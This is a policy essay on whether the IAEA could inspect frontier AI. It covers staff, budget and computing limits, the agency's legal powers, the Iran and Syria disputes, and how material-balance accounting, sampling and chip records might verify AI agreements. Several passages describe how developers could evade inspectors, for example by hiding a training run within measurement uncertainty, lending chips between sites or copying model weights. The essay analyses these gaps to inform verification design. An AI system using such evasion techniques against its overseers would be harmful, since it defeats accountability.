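Professional staff work on fixed-term contracts, and the agency's rotation policy requires many of them to leave after a limited time. Of the 1,136 in post in June 2025, 83 were on their final contract and 277 would reach retirement age within seven years. Thirty of those due to retire by 2027 worked in safeguards. Rotation suits AI better than nuclear accounting in one respect, because it brings in people with recent experience. But staff who know they will have to leave may be looking for another job, quite possibly at a company under inspection.

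Geographical balance should not be much of an obstacle to hiring AI specialists. The Statute makes "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the main consideration in hiring, and the requirement to recruit as widely as possible is secondary. In 2025 the Far East had 52 fewer professional staff than its contribution to the budget would justify, and North America had 31 fewer. The agency could therefore improve its balance by hiring several dozen specialists from China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada. This would be a problem if the agency oversaw AI, because it would be inspecting companies from the same countries.

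Grossi has also capped staff costs at 75 per cent of the operational budget, and they now stand at 74 per cent. On a budget of €436.1 million, the agency could spend about €3 million more on staff before reaching the cap, enough for 15 people at an assumed €200,000 each. He could raise the cap, but with a fixed budget every additional salary would reduce what the agency can spend on equipment, travel and laboratories.

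### Computing on the agency's own premises

The department runs much of its computing, including its chatbot, on the agency's own machines to protect confidentiality. Experts at the 2025 workshop named computing infrastructure, resources and information security among the limits on AI in safeguards.

A language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. It fits on two specialised 80-gigabyte chips, with a little room for the documents it is working on. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such chips, or four servers with eight chips each. If a server costs €350,000, four would cost €1.4 million, more than the €1 million that the 2026 regular budget sets aside for all major capital investment in verification. The department hopes to raise another €11.1 million from donors,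 but it also has to replace old equipment, which it forecasts will cost more from the late 2020s than members have usually contributed.

Offline use also restricts the choice of models. The department can download an openly released model and run it on its own offline computers. The most capable commercial models usually run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, where confidential safeguards data cannot go. Staff can try these models on public documents, but they cannot learn how well the models handle the department's real work.

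An AI overseer would face the opposite secrecy problem, because the developer's model would need protecting. The developer would probably want inspectors to test it on company machines. The overseer would then need less computing power of its own, but it would have to trust that the company's computers were running the right model and keeping an accurate log.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, is an example of an organisation built for this task. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, though these figures may have changed since. At €1.15 to the pound, that budget was roughly €76 million, or 44 per cent of what the IAEA spends from its regular budget on nuclear verification worldwide. The institute also has priority access to Britain's national AI supercomputers.

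It has also tested models from leading developers before release, under voluntary agreements. This access lets its staff learn how a new model fails while the developer can still change it. The IAEA has no comparable arrangement, and nobody outside the agency has to submit a model to it.

The institute also falls short of being a full AI overseer, because it has skilled staff but no legal power to demand a model, so a developer can decline. The IAEA has binding rights of access for nuclear safeguards in most of the world, but few people who could examine a frontier model. A full overseer would need testers like the institute's and treaty rights like the agency's, and neither organisation could quickly acquire what it lacks.

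The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the IAEA, which has never needed a large AI staff. For example, a cask detector for use in 50 plants does not require 100 machine-learning specialists.

### What a small inspection unit would cost

The following estimate rests on assumptions that a reader can change. Suppose a unit at the IAEA examines two models a year from each of five developers, and each examination takes six testers eight weeks. That is

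10 × 6 × 8 = 480 weeks of work.

If each tester spends 22 weeks a year on examinations and the rest on training, leave and writing new tests, the unit needs 22 testers. Another 13 people could run the computers, protect companies' secrets, check records, handle legal questions and manage the unit, bringing the total to 35.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 35 people at €200,000 | €7.0 million |
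| Computing | 200 rented chips at €3 an hour, in use half the time | €2.6 million |
| Travel, secure rooms and contractors | Round allowance | €2.0 million |
| Total | | €11.6 million |

If the agency had to double the testers' pay to attract them, the total would rise to €16 million. If each examination took 16 weeks instead of eight, the unit would need 44 testers. Even the larger sums are modest for an international organisation. The basic unit would cost less than a tenth of the contributions that members had failed to pay by May 2026.

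However, dividing the unit's 22 testers among hacking, biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and the detection of deceptive models would leave only four or five for each subject, and one resignation could stop work on that subject. The estimate also assumes that developers cooperate and that nobody has to search for undeclared data centres.

With no growth in the regular budget, the money would have to come from the agency's other work. If it came from verification, the basic unit would take 6.8 per cent of the verification budget while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is growing. Recruiting 35 people would also take about 40 per cent of the professional appointments the agency makes in a typical year. States that wanted the IAEA to oversee AI without weakening nuclear inspections would have to contribute more money and pay it on time.

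### Acquiring expertise after the mandate

Those who think the IAEA could oversee AI can point out that it had no inspectors when states founded it in 1957. It carried out its first inspections in the early 1960s and expanded them greatly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Inspectors began to take environmental samples routinely only in the 1990s, after the agency had missed Iraq's secret programme. The agency developed these skills after states gave it the task. On this argument, the number of AI specialists it has in 2026 is no better a guide to its future than the number of inspectors it had in 1957 would have been.

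The British institute began in 2023 as a small government taskforce and had more than 100 technical staff about two years later, so a public body can hire quickly in this field if a government gives it money and some freedom over pay. A new international organisation could ask for the same freedom from the start, but the IAEA would need an exception to its staff rules, and some of its other staff might resent that.

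The precedent is weaker in other ways. In 1957 most nuclear experts worked for governments or in government-funded laboratories, so a state that wanted the agency to succeed could send some. Today a government that wanted to lend frontier AI specialists would first have to hire them away from companies. Nuclear knowledge also stays useful for longer. The agency gives new inspectors a six-month introductory course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025, and what they learn about measuring plutonium will still apply when they retire. If an AI inspector spent six months learning to test one generation of models, developers could replace those models before the course ended.

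## What the agency may inspect, and what happens when a state refuses

The IAEA's legal powers come from its Statute, its safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol, so more money and staff would not widen them. These texts all concern nuclear material or related activities, so the agency can ask about AI only where AI affects such material or activities.

### What the texts cover

Under Article II of the IAEA Statute, the agency must promote atomic energy and ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Article III lets it apply safeguards to that assistance, to arrangements between states if the parties ask, and to a state's own activities "in the field of atomic energy" if that state asks. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to the project or arrangement under safeguards, so they could inspect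 a data centre only if it met that condition. Inspectors use this access to account for nuclear material and to check that the state is keeping its promises on military use, health and safety.

The IAEA's Statute gives only weak support for the agency to verify an AI treaty. Article III allows safeguards on "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties request them, and does not repeat the words about atomic energy there, so two governments could argue that it covers an AI treaty between them. But the agency's stated objective is confined to atomic energy, and Article XII deals with reactors, irradiated fuel and fissionable material. A general AI mandate would need a new agreement or an amended Statute. An amendment requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members.

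The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, limits safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that a state does not divert nuclear material to nuclear explosives. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs for this. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed points in a plant and see the records kept there.

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) expands what a state reports to the agency to include places without nuclear material. The state describes its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge rotor tubes. It also reports exports of listed equipment. According to VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), the list of manufacturing activities is meant to cover key chokepoints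 in the fuel cycle.

The Board of Governors can change the Protocol's lists on the advice of an expert group, and a change takes effect after four months. The Board could plausibly add the production of software made specially for designing centrifuges. Adding AI chips in general would be much harder to justify, because the lists exist to help the agency find undeclared nuclear work.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept. The United States accepted nearly all of the Protocol but can exclude anything that affects its national security. The United Kingdom accepted a narrower duty to report research, limited to work done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or otherwise relevant to one. The agency's rights are therefore weakest in the countries where most frontier AI developers work.

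### The duty to keep up with technology

Paragraph 6 of the standard agreement requires the agency to "take full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards". The phrase "in the field of safeguards" limits this duty to the way the agency carries out safeguards, so the agency does not have to deal with a new technology such as AI just because it is important.

The clause also requires the agency to make safeguards as cost-effective as it can. Its examples of how to do this are containment (for instance with seals), random sampling, and concentrating on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material readily usable in weapons. The same clause binds the agency in Article 6 of *INFCIRC/214*, its safeguards agreement with Iran.

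If a neural network can find cask movements in camera footage more reliably than older software, the agency has a duty to consider using it. If a state starts to enrich uranium with a new kind of laser, the agency has the right to inspect the plant because it contains uranium, though it still has to work out how to inspect the new process. A company that trains a language model has no such material, so the agency lacks that basis for inspecting it, however new the technology is.

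Even under the safeguards duty, inspectors' choice of tools is limited. On visits under the Additional Protocol, they may use a method the protocol does not list only if it is technically proven and the Board has approved it after the agency consulted the state. An inspector might therefore need the Board's permission before bringing an AI system on such a visit.

### Four cases

The table applies these texts to a state that has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

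| Case | What the agency could ask for | From whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that helps design centrifuges | A description of the design project and its location, explanations, and possibly a visit | The state responsible for the project | Additional Protocol, Articles 2, 4 and 5 |
| AI running an enrichment plant | Design information, advance notice of relevant changes, operating records, and checks of instruments | The state, which obtains them from the operator | Comprehensive agreement, paragraphs 42–48, 54–58 and 74 |
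| A data centre powered by a reactor | The reactor's fuel accounts, and in some circumstances the use of the data-centre building | The state | Comprehensive agreement, and Additional Protocol, Articles 2, 5 and 18 |
| A frontier model with no nuclear use | Nothing | Nobody | None |

#### Designing centrifuges

Suppose a state's atomic energy organisation trains a model to find rotor shapes that can spin faster without breaking. The state must report this research even if it involves no uranium and takes place abroad. It must describe the project in general terms but need not describe the model, which is only one of the project's tools. If a private firm did the work inside the country without state funding, authorisation or control, the state would have to make "every reasonable effort" to report it.

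If the agency had doubts, it would normally ask the state to explain before requesting a visit, and would then give at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors could look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records. The Protocol does not mention running or copying the model. The state could also ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets.

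The definition of fuel-cycle research excludes theoretical and basic science. A state might therefore not report a model that calculates the stresses in any rotating cylinder, although centrifuge designers could use it. The definition also excludes weapon design, so a state would not have to declare a model that helped with the explosive parts of a bomb and involved no nuclear material.

The agency has even less access to a general-purpose model from a foreign company. If engineers used one to improve a rotor, their state would have to declare the centrifuge project. The AI company would not be developing an enrichment process, so its government would have nothing to declare.

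#### Running an enrichment plant

The agency has its strongest rights here, because the plant handles nuclear material. The state must supply design information before the plant receives nuclear material, and must give advance notice of modifications that matter for safeguards. Inspectors can visit to verify the design.

If an AI controller adjusted the flow of uranium gas every second and also wrote the operating log, inspectors would not want to rely on that log. They could weigh the cylinders themselves, take samples and compare the results with the log. They may also check the functioning and calibration of "measuring and control equipment", which arguably lets them ask how the controller handles readings that enter the accounts. They would have good reason to ask whether the controller could rearrange the flow to enrich uranium beyond the declared level.

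Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, but they can ask the operator to carry out a particular operation. They also have no general right to the controller's code or training data. The national regulator is responsible for assessing whether the controller might cause an accident.

#### Powering a data centre

Inspectors can account for the reactor's fuel, but their access to the data centre depends on whether it is inside the nuclear "site", which the state defines in the design information it gives the agency. If it is, the state has to describe the building and its use, and inspectors may enter it, sometimes with two hours' notice during an inspection of the site. They would be looking for undeclared nuclear material or activities and could not demand to know what the chips were computing.

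A site also includes installations next to the plant for the "provision or use of essential services". The Protocol's examples, such as waste stores, are closely connected with nuclear work, so a data centre might not qualify just because it draws electricity straight from the reactor. If the data centre is outside the site but might be functionally related to it, the agency can ask the state what happens there and who runs it. The state could probably satisfy that request by naming the technology company.

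A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, after making an arrangement with the agency. The usual example is submarine propulsion, but powering a military data centre might also qualify, and the agency could then be unable to inspect even the reactor.

#### A model with no nuclear use

No one is obliged to answer the agency's questions about an ordinary frontier model. The Statute says members should share information that they judge helpful to the agency. Under Article 8 of the Protocol, a state may offer access to additional places. A government could therefore invite inspectors into an AI laboratory, but under the Protocol the inspectors would be looking for nuclear material or activities.

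### The procedure after a refusal

If the information a state provides is inadequate, the agency can request a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspections don't cover. It must consult the state first, and can visit those additional places only if the state agrees. In 1993, North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and the agency could not force entry.

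The dispute then moves up in steps:

1. The Board can call on the state to act without delay if it considers the action essential and urgent, even while a formal dispute is still under way.
2. If the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, the Board may report the state on that ground alone. It does not need proof of a weapons programme.
3. When the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it calls for a remedy and reports the state to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
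4. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

The agency cannot impose fines or economic sanctions. The Security Council can order sanctions, but each of its five permanent members has a veto.

### Iran

The current dispute with Iran began when inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites and Iran did not satisfactorily explain them. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States soon joined the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended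 cooperation with the agency later that month under a parliamentary law.

Grossi signed an agreement on practical arrangements with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo that September. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to his statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all field verification. ABNA, an Iranian news agency, quotes Grossi as telling the Board on 8 June that inspectors had carried out one routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant the week before.

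When the Board met again in September, more than six months into the war, Grossi said that inspectors still could not resume field verification, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The June visit to Bushehr therefore appears to have been the only exception since February. By September, the agency had gone more than a year without seeing the sites bombed in 2025.

The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency's yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235 for one weapon, which gives

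440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6,

or enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. The agency believed that more than 200 kg remained at one site. In October Grossi said he thought the material had not moved since the last inspection in 2025, but that inspectors had to confirm this on the spot, according to the Lebanese outlet Sawt Beirut. Satellite images and change-detection software can help analysts watch the entrance to a tunnel. They cannot weigh the uranium inside.

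Iran denies breaking its obligations, and its foreign ministry blames the loss of access on the American and Israeli attacks. PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) quotes the government as calling routine inspections under continuing attack "materially impracticable". Few inspectorates would send staff into a plant under bombardment, so Iran is an imperfect test of what happens when a state simply refuses. However, the unexplained traces and the Board's first finding came before the bombing. According to Iran International, Grossi said in June that Iran was deciding what inspectors could see, although its legal obligations still applied.

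The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. It was Iran's first referral in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block action.

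A state can refuse inspections even when no veto protects it from sanctions. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored earlier UN sanctions on Iran through a veto-proof mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and China disputed the move, and Iran still did not open the bombed sites. In June 2026 Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), but by October he said that the details depended on talks between Iran and the United States.

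### Syria

Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in September 2007. Syria claimed it had been a military site with no nuclear purpose and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. The inspectors found man-made uranium particles, but Syria refused follow-up visits. By 2011 the agency nevertheless considered it very likely that the building had been a reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

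The case stayed open until the Syrian government fell in December 2024. The new authorities then cooperated, which led to the agency's September 2026 report confirming the reactor. The agency had never treated the stalled inquiry as a reason to clear Syria, and the samples and records collected over the years remained useful.

The answer came 19 years after the bombing, however, even though the standard agreement's aim is "timely detection". The delay did little direct harm because the reactor no longer existed. An inspectorate for frontier AI would have much less time. If it took even two years to establish that a developer had concealed a dangerous model, the developer might have released several newer ones by then.

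### Whether inspection is worth having without enforcement

These difficulties are central to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), which draws on examples from Iran, Syria and Russia. Only the Iranian example concerns the IAEA. The other two concern chemical weapons and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure.

- **Iran.** The agency reported Iran's earlier secret programme to the Security Council. Sanctions led to negotiations and to the 2015 deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018 after a change of president, and the deal lost much of its force.
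- **Syria.** The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia had pledged to support Syria.
- **Russia.** The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW opened no official investigation into these allegations.

Wasil concludes that an agreement on AI would last only as long as the major powers wanted it. Governments decide whether to act on any violation that inspectors find. In November 2024 he wrote that the nuclear deal had not fully dissolved and that other countries still supported it. Its collapse since then has strengthened his argument.

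The usual reply is that an inspectorate can detect and report a violation even if it cannot punish it. Wasil himself accepts that inspectors provide valuable information. Without the agency's environmental samples, governments would have had to rely on their own intelligence services, which other governments might not have believed. A credible report can also support measures outside the Security Council. For AI, states that make advanced chips could agree in advance to stop exports to any country that refused inspections.

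The reply is convincing as long as inspectors have access. They found the uranium traces in Iran because they had been able to take samples. Now they cannot say how much enriched uranium survived, so the agency has lost part of its ability to detect as well as to enforce. It can still warn other governments by reporting that it cannot verify, and Syria's former government could not prevent it from doing so. But governments cannot tell from such a report whether the state is building a weapon or merely obstructing inspectors. With AI, if a state closed a data centre to inspectors, other governments would have to decide how to respond without knowing what was inside.

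### Reaching companies through their governments

The IAEA makes safeguards agreements with states, but companies build most frontier AI. Wasil describes the IAEA as ensuring that companies do not violate international agreements, but the agency has no direct authority over companies. The state must give the agency information and access, and is in breach if the agency does not get them.

Nuclear safeguards already apply to private companies through their governments. The standard agreement requires the state to run a national system to account for nuclear material, and governments use licences and national law to make plant owners provide the figures. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement if every participating government first gave a national authority the power to require developers to provide training records and access. It could also copy the standard agreement's geographic scope,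 which covers activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. This would help with a company that designs a model in one country and trains it in another.

The harder problem would arise if a developer refused access and its government supported the refusal. The inspectorate would then have to report the government. Iran depends on Russia and China to protect it in the Security Council, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, could each veto action against themselves.

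## Which safeguards tools would work on AI

The IAEA has no right to inspect AI companies, but anyone may copy its methods. In the study that describes the OSIS database, Krawec also examined which of those methods would suit AI. She looked for counterparts to 24 tools that the safeguards department uses in state evaluation, both for model development and for computing hardware. She has worked at the agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Christina Krawec*.

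Krawec considered how hard each AI counterpart would be to build, and whether it could start within a year or would take much longer. She also asked who would be willing and able to run it, and whether one party could do so alone or several countries would have to cooperate. She takes no position on whether to create an "IAEA for AI", but she thinks most people who reject the idea point to broad differences between nuclear technology and AI and overlook the individual tools.

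Many of the agency's tools measure nuclear material, so they cannot be applied directly to AI. Several others, including open-source analysis and voluntary reporting, do not depend on radioactivity, and Krawec thinks some of these could shape policy soon. In the three cases she discusses at length, the tools that require more authority over developers are less feasible.

The ratings are one author's judgements, and others might be more or less hopeful about what companies would accept. They also measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal, and the tool she rates lowest of the three would probably provide the strongest evidence.

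### Three tools and their counterparts

#### An open-source database

Krawec rates a public counterpart of OSIS as highly feasible. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures, leaks, social media posts and hardware shipping records, and tag each entry by country, company, model and hardware. Independent researchers could build it if they had the money, because no government or developer would have to agree.

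Suppose a developer says it has 10,000 advanced chips at one site. A supplier's press release, shipping records and a planning application for a larger power connection all suggest that it has about 15,000. A regulator or journalist could then ask the developer about the difference of about 5,000 chips, although this evidence wouldn't prove that the developer lied.

Users of an AI database would have few formal declarations to compare it with, unlike the IAEA's analysts. The database would also miss much of what developers keep secret, such as models they never release, and Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. She also suggests studying whether optical, radar and thermal satellite images can show how a data centre operates, since its heat could help analysts estimate its electricity use.

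#### Voluntary reporting

Under the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states can report more than their agreements require, such as trade in uranium ore concentrate, shipping routes, or transfers too small for the compulsory rules. They can also report monthly or quarterly where the Additional Protocol requires only a yearly report.

AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests adding the amount of computing used, known cases of misuse, and detailed results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on the companies' willingness. Researchers and civil society could press for more disclosure, and governments could threaten legislation. She thinks a formal agreement among developers on what to publish would be harder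 to achieve.

Under nuclear safeguards, states' voluntary reports come on top of compulsory ones, so the agency can check one against the other. An AI scheme that relied only on voluntary reports would lack this check, so a developer could leave out a bad test result and outsiders might have no reason to suspect anything.

#### Hardware inventories

A nuclear plant has to count and measure all its nuclear material and send the agency an itemised list with the type, quantity, form and location. For AI, the developer or data-centre operator would give a verification body a confidential list of its chips, processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

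Krawec rates this as the least feasible of the three because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists. That may be too pessimistic for a single country, whose government could require inventories from data centres on its territory under ordinary law and send its own officials to check them. The low rating is reasonable for an international agreement, because rival governments would have little reason to trust the results of those checks.

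### A material balance for plutonium

The IAEA uses inventories to calculate the material unaccounted for, the gap between what a plant should have and what it measures. Take a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 44 kg at the end:

40 + 800 − 790 − 44 = 6 kg unaccounted for.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts the expected measurement uncertainty for a balance at such a plant at 1 per cent (one standard deviation). On 800 kg that is 8 kg, so a difference of 6 kg is within the expected error. But 8 kg is also the significant quantity for plutonium, so the typical measurement error at this plant is as large as the loss that inspectors most want to detect.

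Evaluators commonly treat a difference as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations. The table shows how this would work at the example plant if errors are normally distributed and inspectors look only for losses.

| Difference that triggers an alarm | False alarms when nothing is missing | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 kg (two standard deviations) | About 1 balance in 44 | 16% |
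| More than 24 kg (three standard deviations) | About 1 balance in 740 | 2% |

If inspectors relied on the yearly balance alone, a state could probably remove 8 kg unnoticed. It would not have to falsify its records, because the loss would look like measurement error. At a plant that handled only 80 kg a year, the standard deviation would be 0.8 kg, and the same loss would be ten times that. Large plants therefore also need checks such as cameras, seals and sometimes continuous inspection.

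Inspectors must also be able to measure the closing stock. The IAEA (2026) reports that at the end of July 2025, weeks after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, it reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. The check of Iran's declared stock was already overdue.

### The same calculation for chips

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 advanced chips, receives 2,000, ships out 500 and counts 11,400 at the end:

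10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 11,400 = 100 chips missing.

This result is much easier to interpret than the plutonium balance because inspectors can count chips exactly, as they can fuel assemblies and other nuclear items. According to the agency's glossary, the difference for such nuclear items should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that should be investigated. The operator might find that 60 chips went back to the manufacturer without a record and that 40 are in a storeroom. If it cannot explain the difference, inspectors have grounds to suspect diversion.

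An operator who wanted to hide the loss could list 11,500 chips and hope that nobody counted them all. Inspectors would not have to. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number that are false, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every false one. For 11,500 listed chips, 100 of them false, and a 10 per cent chance of missing them all, inspectors would need to check 262 chips chosen at random. If only 10 were false, they would need to check 2,366. The formula assumes that an inspector can always tell a false item from a real one, so the chips would need serial numbers that are hard to forge.

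Other ways of deceiving nuclear inspectors would work with chips. Two data centres could lend each other hardware before an inspection, so that inspectors counted the same chips twice. The agency deals with this at nuclear plants by inspecting them simultaneously or at random with short notice. An operator could report missing chips as scrap, just as a nuclear plant could hide a loss by exaggerating its waste. To check such reports, inspectors would have to see the broken chips or watch their destruction.

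Negotiators would still have to decide how many missing chips matter, because chips have no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold. A hundred chips would add little to a cluster that trains frontier models. But if a finished model with a trillion parameters needs at least 25 specialised chips to run, 100 could run up to four copies. An agreement that limits training could therefore tolerate losses that would be serious under an agreement meant to stop the use of stolen models. Small losses at many sites could also add up, so the body would need to total them by country as well as by data centre.

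Inspectors could account for every chip at a declared site and still miss a site that nobody declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the IAEA's distinction between a *correct* declaration, whose contents are true, and a *complete* one, which leaves nothing out. Counting chips tests whether the declaration is correct. To test whether it is complete, inspectors would need records that begin at the factory. They could compare what each manufacturer reports shipping with what its buyers report receiving, as the agency does when nuclear material moves between plants.

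*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this kind of tracking as crucial, because chips are the physical basis of AI development. Chips sold before the records began would be a weak point, because their owners would have to declare them and inspectors might find it hard to establish how many existed.

### Why the balance fails for models

A material balance works because plutonium that leaves a store is no longer in the store. Model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, behave differently. If a developer has one set of weights at the start of the year, receives none, ships none and still has one at the end, the balance is

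1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0.

Even a careful count of a model's weights would not show whether someone had copied them, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours.

A developer can make copying harder by encrypting the weights, limiting who can use them and watching for large outgoing transfers. An inspector could check whether these protections are in place, but that would not establish how many copies exist. If an employee took the weights before the protections were introduced, later inspections of the data centre might not reveal it.

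Counting chips would still limit what someone could do with a copy of a model, since the copy needs hardware to run on. But it would limit this much less than it limits training, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and running a single copy takes far fewer. A batch of missing chips that looks trivial in the yearly balance could be enough to run one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the same objection as Afina and Lewis, that physical evidence is missing, and applies it to AI capabilities. An "IAEA for AI" that ignored this objection would copy the agency without the evidence it depends on. The argument is sound for rules about what a model may be able to do, but it does not apply to limits on how many chips a site may have, because inspectors can count chips as they count centrifuges.

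The nuclear comparison can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that many of their uses of the comparison do not require the two fields to be alike, and that finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Copying a policy directly, she notes, requires closer similarity. Chips, unlike model weights, are similar enough to nuclear items to meet that requirement.

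### Checking what a declared chip is doing

An accurate inventory shows only that a developer owns 11,400 chips. The chips could be running a customer service program or training a model that breaks an agreement, so inspectors would also need to check how the developer uses them.

#### Accounting for the calculations

Baker and colleagues consider *operations accounting*, which means keeping track of the calculations the chips perform. It can be used with or without mechanisms built into the chips.

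Suppose each of the 11,400 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs for 90 days at an average of 40 per cent of its maximum speed. Together they perform about

11,400 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the developer's declared work accounts for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 10²⁵ remain unexplained. An inspector could ask for records of those operations and compare them with the site's electricity use.

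The weak point is the average speed. Inspectors can count the chips exactly, but their speed varies with the program and is hard to establish from outside. If inspectors can only narrow the average to between 30 and 50 per cent, the total lies between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁵. At the lower end, almost all of it is accounted for. A developer could hide a forbidden training run in this uncertainty, much as a state could hide 8 kg of plutonium in the measurement error of a large plant.

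#### Records kept by the chips

More precise checks would need hardware support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposed that states require chips for very large AI projects to contain verification mechanisms.

In one hypothetical version, the chips would record a short digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals during training. The developer would later give inspectors the records of the training run. The inspectors would choose a short stretch at random, repeat the calculation on a computer they trust, and check that the result matches the fingerprint. If the developer had invented the records, the result and the fingerprint should differ.

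This method depends on a complete inventory, because a developer could do the forbidden work on undeclared chips. It also creates a secrecy problem, since repeating the calculation may require access to the training data and the model.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms negotiators have managed, but only with substantial preparation. Someone has to develop affordable, secure ways to check hardware without exposing private information. States also need to set up an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. His conclusion covers projects that need thousands of specialised chips. He points out that algorithms and data are much harder to track, so a rule would become ineffective if developers could develop dangerous abilities with little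 hardware.

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also think there are workable ways to verify international agreements on AI. They see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields, such as weapons. They recommend research and policy changes now to lower the cost of later agreements and ease security concerns.

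The terms of an agreement should also depend on what inspectors can verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a system in which international approval depends on a developer's case that its model is safe. Researchers understand AI safety too poorly for the paper to discuss this in detail, so it mostly uses limits on the amount of computing in training. Inspectors could measure compliance with such a limit, but a model that stays below it may still be dangerous.

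### Who could run each tool

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by the cooperation they require. Some need little or no access to the country under suspicion, some need its approval, and others need rules for advanced hardware. The tools above can be sorted the same way.

| Tool | What it needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Money and analysts | Researchers or a government |
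| Satellite images of data centres | Images and analysts | Researchers or a government |
| Voluntary reports | Developers' consent | Developers, with pressure from outside |
| Hardware inventories within one country | A national law | A national authority |
| Hardware inventories that rival states can trust | An agreement and access to sites | An international inspectorate, or inspectors from the states concerned |
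| Checks on the use of chips | Access to records or suitable hardware | A national authority at home; the parties' inspectors or an international body abroad |

All of these tools could operate without the IAEA. The first four could start without any international inspectorate, and two rival governments could run the others by inspecting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under some nuclear treaties. An international inspectorate becomes useful when many states take part or when rivals refuse to admit each other's staff. It would need a mandate before demanding its first inventory, and the IAEA's agreements do not provide that mandate.

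Oversight by national authorities would have gaps too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the task with financial regulation, which works through banks. A cloud company could similarly report customers who rent unusually large numbers of chips, but a developer with its own data centre has no such intermediary. The paper predicts that a system with several layers would work better than a single institution.

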